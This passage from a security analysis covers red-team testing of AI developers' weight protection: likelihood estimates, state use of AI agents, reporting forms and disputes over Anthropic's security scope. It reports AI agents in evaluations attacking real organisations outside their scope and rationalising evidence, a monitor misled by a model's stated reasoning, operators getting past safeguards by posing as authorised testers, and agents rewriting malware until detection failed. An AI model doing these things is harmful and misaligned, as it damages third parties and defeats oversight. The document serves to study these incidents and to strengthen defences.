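The AI developer's invented contract had a c of 0.42. Suppose agents let the developer count four more of RAND's methods as fully tested: a single zero-day, a large supply of zero-days, deliberate back doors and sabotaged machine-learning components. This generous assumption raises c to 0.51. The table shows how a clean result would then change the estimate of the board member who starts at 10%.

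| Scope | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract (c = 0.42) | 12.3% | 15.2% | 16.1% |
| With the four extra methods (c = 0.51) | 13.0% | 17.1% | 18.6% |

Perfect testers with the wider scope would leave the board member more than 80% sure that the state could get the weights.

Better testers strengthen the evidence for a narrow claim much more than for a broad one. In the example of a granted foothold, a clean result raised the board member's estimate that the inner layer would stop the state from 30% to 52%. If agents had a 95% chance of exposing a weak inner layer, instead of the human testers' 60%, a clean result would raise the estimate from 30% to about 90%. An AI developer that wants strong evidence from agents should therefore place them inside the network and have them test one layer.

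The formula also assumes that the board member's starting estimate stays the same, but it should fall if states have the same agents. Suppose the board member decides that better attack tools have cut the company's chance of resisting a state attack from 10% to 5%. Under the original contract, a clean result from perfect testers would raise that to only 8.3%, which is still below the 10% estimate from before the agents existed.

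### States with the same agents

There is good evidence that states use these tools. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people made a handful of decisions in each intrusion. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included supposedly stolen logins that didn't work. The operators got past its safeguards partly by pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests.

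Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that every class of attacker the company investigated had since adopted this way of working. It describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, diplomacy or defence. The operator's activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to the SVR, the agency behind the SolarWinds attack. AI agents checked for signs that security products had detected the operator's malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until nothing flagged it, while the human mainly adjusted the instructions.

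That loop should worry anyone who relies on detecting known tools. A defender could once slow a spy down by publishing a way to recognise a program that had taken months to write. If agents can rewrite the program quickly, the defender has to do more work than the spy.

The same operator also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to infect selected guests. A client's testers could hardly ever use the route these agents were working on, because it runs through a supplier the client has never heard of and through hotel guests who haven't consented to the test. Cheap agents widen a state's choice of routes at least as much as they improve a tester's search of the permitted ones.

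Anthropic can report only the operations it catches on its own models, and it says it found no use of its most capable models in these intrusions. A state that wants privacy can download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, and run it where no AI company can see what it does. AISI estimated that such models trailed the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautioned that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the later jump that began with Mythos Preview. If they don't, a developer with early access to the best models could have a real advantage for a while.

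RAND classifies attackers partly by the number of people in an operation, and these cases make that number a less reliable measure of what an attacker can do. Anthropic found individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. An attacker with an OC3 budget may now be able to do some of what RAND expected of OC4. Surviving a test by ten human professionals is weaker evidence of security than it was in 2024, even against criminals.

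### Repairing first

Defenders have some advantages. A company can give its AI agents the source code, the network plans and a login on the first day, while a state has to steal them. The company can also test a change before it goes live. If it finds and closes each hole before anyone else finds it, it doesn't matter that the state has equally good agents.

This is a strong argument for testing, and the evidence from a clean result understates the benefit. Suppose that 10% of companies like the invented developer could resist the state. Of the remaining 90%, 42% have a route within the scope, and half of those also have a route outside it. If perfect agents find every route in scope and the companies close them all, the share that could resist rises from 10% to about 29%. This increase comes from the repairs, since testing alone could only have identified which companies needed them.

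But the repairs also remove the test's value as evidence. The companies that are still vulnerable can now be breached only by routes outside the test's scope, so they would all pass the next round, and another clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1. New mistakes and new software would restore some of that value over time. A state facing companies like these would put more effort into bribery, break-ins and attacks through suppliers, which is another reason for c to fall as agents improve.

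Fixing flaws is also slower than finding them. The federal agency in CISA's 2023 test took more than two weeks to install an available fix, even after a warning. Agents can draft a repair quickly, but someone has to check that it doesn't break anything, and some flaws are in equipment that only the manufacturer can change. If a company's agents find 300 flaws in a month and its engineers can fix 100, the company is left with a list of 200 open flaws that would help any spy who obtained it.

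Constant testing can also make detection harder. Administrators may set their alarms to ignore the testing agents, and the alarms would then also ignore an intruder who takes over one of the agents' machines. A company should still run a few quiet, unannounced tests whose traffic the defenders have no reason to ignore.

### When the agent leaves the scope

In 2026 several models being tested attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the search had missed.

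All four of Anthropic's incidents began with a human mistake. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In one incident, the model attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's. In another, it published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

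Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Before looking more closely, it had thought they simply mistook the internet for a simulation. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did or had any goal beyond the exercise. One of the models stopped when it worked out that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns from that point.

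Writing limits into the rules of engagement helps, but it isn't enough by itself. None of the four sets of instructions in the incidents listed the systems in scope, an omission that no human testing firm would accept. When Anthropic reran parts of one test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But in a recreated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

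That exercise resembles a test of a well-defended company. An agent that cannot get in through the permitted systems may start looking at others, so the clients with the best security could face the greatest risk of an out-of-scope attack.

Something outside the agent must therefore enforce the limits, such as a firewall that blocks every address not on the list. At the university, a person watched each session and could stop the agent's program, shut down its machine or cut its connection, and no agent went outside its limits. Nobody can watch 500 copies that closely, so a large test would need automatic monitoring. The monitor should check what an agent does and not rely on its explanation. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated.

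The contract should also name who must tell an outside organisation that an agent has entered its systems, and who pays for the damage. The victims may not raise the alarm, since two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure said they had not noticed anything, according to Fortune (2026). The two testers in Iowa were jailed after entering one building whose owner had not agreed, and an agent could make the same mistake at dozens of companies overnight.

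A strict fence limits the evidence a test can produce. CISA's human testers followed a cracked password from the agency into a partner organisation, and Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic through its suppliers. A fenced agent would have to stop at the boundary in both cases, so a client that uses one should mark every route through a partner or supplier as untested.

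## What a test can legitimately show and how to report it

A red-team test that leaves many routes untested can still support several claims narrower than "a state could not take our weights". Each claim depends on a particular measurement, which the testers should plan before they start because they often can't reconstruct it afterwards.

### Five claims and the measurements behind them

| Claim | Measurement |
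|---|---|
| A named weakness exists | A record of the steps, detailed enough for someone else to repeat them on the same version of the system |
| A named control worked | The number and kinds of attempts against it, with logs showing that this control stopped them |
| Detection and response took so many hours | The times of the testers' first action, the first alarm that somebody acted on, and the testers' loss of access |
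| An attacker of the tested class needs at least this effort | Person-weeks, grants and results from several independent teams |
| A repair held on retest | The original attack and variations on it, repeated against the repaired system |

A claim that a weakness exists is easy to support. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors how Anthropic's models behave inside the company. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Finding nothing in those three weeks would have been very weak evidence that the monitoring was secure.

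To credit a control, the client has to know why the attack failed. In CISA's test of the infrastructure operator, one employee ran the testers' malicious programs and a security control blocked them, so that control deserves credit. If the attack had failed because the testers ran out of time, no control would deserve credit. Repetition helps because each attempt takes little effort. If an email filter stops all 60 malicious attachments the testers send, the client can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar attachments would get through.

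A report of detection times can mislead by leaving out the intrusions that nobody noticed. Suppose the defenders respond to one intrusion after 9 hours and another after 31, but never notice a third during the twelve-week test. Reporting only the 20-hour average of the first two would hide the worst result, so the client should list all three and record the last as "more than twelve weeks". The client should also compare these times with how long a theft would take. A 31-hour response would interrupt a thief who needed 44 hours to copy the weights, but not one who had compressed them and needed only three hours.

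A claim about how much effort an attack requires is the hardest to support. If a team fails after 24 person-weeks, the client can't conclude that an attacker needs more than 24, because another team might have succeeded in two. If five independent teams each fail after 24 person-weeks, the client can say with 95% confidence that a similar team would succeed at most about 45% of the time with that much work. A single success is firmer evidence, because a team that gets in after ten person-weeks shows that ten can be enough.

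A retest should include attempts to get around the repair, since Honeywell's corrections to Multics introduced the flaw that let the tiger team back in.

### A reporting form

Reporting these claims in a standard form would make it harder to broaden them. The table shows an example for the AI developer's hypothetical test and result.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker class imitated | A criminal group (RAND's OC3), with less than half the labour of the largest such operation |
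| Scope | The company's own network and cloud accounts; emails to work addresses; one attempt to enter the head office |
| Exclusions | Everything else, including threats, homes, personal devices and suppliers' systems, with a reason and a name for each |
| Person-weeks | 120 (ten people, 2 March to 22 May 2026) |
| Grants | A foothold on one server; a harmless package in the company's code; a supplier's login; a volunteer employee's login |
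| Target | A dummy file stored beside one copy of the weights |
| Result | The testers reached the file's server but did not copy the file; the defenders took seven days to respond |
| Routes untouched | 20 of RAND's 38 attack methods (coverage table attached) |
| Expiry date | 22 November 2026, or the next major change to the systems |
| Access and editing rights | The testers saw the network plans but not the source code; the company could correct errors but not remove findings |

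The last line follows a good example from a different kind of review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument about the danger from its own models misbehaving. In two paragraphs, they give readers what they need to judge how far to trust the review. They begin by saying that they relied only on the company's internal version of its risk report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, that it redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but no new conclusions.

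Setting the expiry date involves the most guesswork. A weakness remains until somebody repairs it, so a report of one doesn't expire on a schedule, but a clean result becomes less reliable as the company changes. In the earlier example, an administrator exposed a copy of the weights about once every two years. At that rate, if the company relies on a clean result for six months, there is a 22% chance that such a mistake will have happened by the end of that period.

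A test result should expire early after events such as a move to a new cloud provider or the arrival of much better attack tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on AISI's hardest range, where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. A company that had passed a test by the older model would have needed a new test when the newer model appeared.

### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose the developer's website describes this test by saying, "An elite team could not reach our weights."

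Almost every word goes beyond the facts on the form. "Elite" praises the testers instead of giving their attacker class and the person-weeks they spent. "Could not" implies that the team was incapable, but the form records only that it did not succeed in twelve weeks. "Reach" is wrong because the testers reached the server and failed only to copy the file. "Our weights" is also wrong because the target was a dummy file beside one copy of the weights.

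The facts support this statement:

"Between 2 March and 22 May 2026, ten testers imitating a criminal group tried and failed to copy a dummy file stored beside one copy of our weights. We gave them a foothold on one server, a package in our code and two logins. They reached the server that held the file, and we took seven days to respond. RAND lists 38 attack methods, and the testers did not try 20 of them, including extortion and tampered equipment. We have not tested whether a state could take the weights, and we will stop citing this result after 22 November."

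If the full report is too long for marketing material, a company can publish a shorter version: "Ten testers imitating criminals failed to copy a dummy weights file in twelve weeks. We did not test against a state." A company that does this alone may look less safe than a competitor that publishes a vaguer sentence, which is a good reason for large customers or regulators to demand the same form from everyone.

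### What Anthropic has claimed

The developer's sentence is invented, and at least one real company has been more careful. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out which attackers the company's ASL-3 security standard should stop. The company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
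| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and zero-days |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Insiders who have that access or can request it |
| Broad, untargeted state campaigns | Insiders whom a state has compromised |

Anthropic gives too little detail about the tests it mentions in the same document to fill in most of the form. A reader can conclude that the company pays for testing but can't tell how its defences performed. However, Anthropic never cites these tests as evidence of security against states, and it disclaims "total assurance" even against the attackers in scope.

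Anthropic left states out in 2025 because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That judgement depends on what the model could do for a state, so it needs to be made again for every stronger model.

The exclusions have outlasted several generations of models. When Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model and had the same ASL-3 protections. The August report again excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-day attacks. By then, Anthropic was saying that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

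States probably also have more reason to steal models now. The August report predicts that theft will become more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of copying its models' abilities, such as training a rival model on their answers. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from recent discoveries by leading AI companies. An intelligence service that wants to read other countries' messages would value a model that can make such discoveries.

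### Who counts as an insider

Even a published scope can be ambiguous. In November 2025 Habryka argued on LessWrong, the forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and Claude's weights run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An executive at one of these companies could order a theft, and its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Protecting a computer's memory from someone with that access is extremely difficult, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic could not keep its promise.

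Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in the cloud. Clinton later added that the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the complaint. On this reading, a cloud provider's executives can count as "insiders" at Anthropic.

Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people on that reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on the wider one. Another Anthropic employee had understood the exclusion to mean authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. But the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and the employee did not know why the policy was worded that way.

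The policy's text supports Habryka's reading of "insider", because the footnote defining insider risk is attached to the words "internal employees". The accusation of a broken promise is harder to judge, since it also depends on whether a cloud provider's staff could extract the weights. One commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that no employee can access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with physical access to the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Neither side cited a test of such an attack on a machine running Claude.

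Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The argument matters more for criminals and spies. As another commenter noted, hackers often break in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that can't stop its insiders may not be able to stop an outsider with an insider's login.

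A company can write next to "sophisticated insiders" on the form how many people the term covers and how many of them work for another employer. The access audit already produces both numbers, and reporting them would have prevented most of this dispute.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not capable states. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Faisal, who relays the account, adds that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at" SL3.

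Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious objection to part of the rating. A company reaches a level only if it has all the required protections, and SL3 requires two independent layers of defence. An outsider can hardly tell whether one layer would survive the failure of the other, or whether a measure that appears to be missing is being kept secret. A reviewer without access therefore has little basis for distinguishing a company at SL3 from one just below it.

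A reviewer can rule out a security level by finding one unmet requirement, and sometimes the company has already disclosed it. SL4 should stop most standard state operations. Anthropic says that its protections are not meant to stop a state that targets it, so a reviewer can conclude that it has not reached SL4 without inspecting its servers.

The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies' security at roughly SL3. This is only weak confirmation if the essay draws on the same public documents as the other reviewers. A rating also differs from a test result because it records which protections a company has, not how well they hold up under attack.

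Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by giving reviewers access. Jurkovic and colleagues mention that the company has since announced more access for independent evaluators than they themselves had. Security reviewers with similar access could check whether the two layers are independent and publish the form with the sensitive details removed.

### Tests that would show more

RAND's requirements for testers become stricter with each level, and each addition makes a clean result stronger evidence. The outside penetration test at SL2 mostly finds common mistakes. At SL3, testers get inside information, which raises d, and the SL4 team's experience with foreign intelligence services should raise it further. That experience may also raise c, because the team can name routes the client had not thought to include.

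No private team can match the secret methods of an SL5 attacker. Nevo's proposal for quarterly attacks by the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command would address this directly. If such a programme raised both c and d to 0.8, a clean result would increase the board member's estimate of the chance that the state would fail from 10% to 24%, compared with 12.3% after the invented developer's test. That is an improvement, but the board member would still think the state would probably succeed.

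The direct cost looks manageable. Forty people working for six weeks each quarter would supply 960 person-weeks a year. At the $9,600 per person-week implied by RAND's budget for OC5, that comes to about $9 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Those 960 person-weeks are less than a fifth of the labour in a single OC4 operation.

Finding the forty people would be harder, as the Pentagon's staff shortages suggest. The agencies also have a conflict of interest, because they could use a flaw in common software for their own spying and may prefer to leave it unfixed. A developer's foreign customers might worry if they learned that the NSA regularly breaks into its systems. If the results are secret, the public gets only the developer's summary, which could be as vague as "an elite team could not reach our weights".

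Some of these problems have partial remedies. A contract could require the agency to tell the developer about every flaw it uses, and require the developer to publish the form with totals instead of details. It would still be illegal for the agency to blackmail the developer's engineers, so some attacks through staff would remain untested.

Rosen wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). This would need fewer people than simulating an attack every quarter. A briefing on how one state recruits engineers or alters network equipment could improve the coverage table immediately, without another test.

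### Claims that rest on the design

A developer can also argue from the way it built the system, as Dijkstra recommended for circuits, instead of from attackers' failures. It might say that a thief who copied the stored weights would get only an encrypted file. That claim follows if five things are true:

- Every stored copy is encrypted.
- The key never leaves a tamper-resistant chip.
- The chip releases decrypted weights only to approved servers.
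- Nobody can read the memory of an approved server.
- No single person can add a server to the approved list.

The argument covers attackers of every class, including those with methods that no tester has, as long as those methods don't make one of the five statements false. It also lets testers do more useful work. They can try to add a server to the list or get the chip to serve an unapproved one, and if they fail, the result supports a specific statement.

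The argument is weak because all five statements must be true. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each one and they are independent, the argument is only 77% likely to be sound. If testing raised the reviewer's confidence in two of them to 99%, that likelihood would rise to 84%. The dispute on LessWrong was largely about the fourth statement, and if a cloud provider's technician can read the memory, the argument fails even if the other four are true. A state can also attack the people who maintain the list or the factory that makes the chip.

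Building a system that supports such arguments is expensive. Rosen's list of needed changes includes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. A company that expects its lead to last a few months may not make these changes voluntarily. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could improve their security considerably and that somebody should compel them to.
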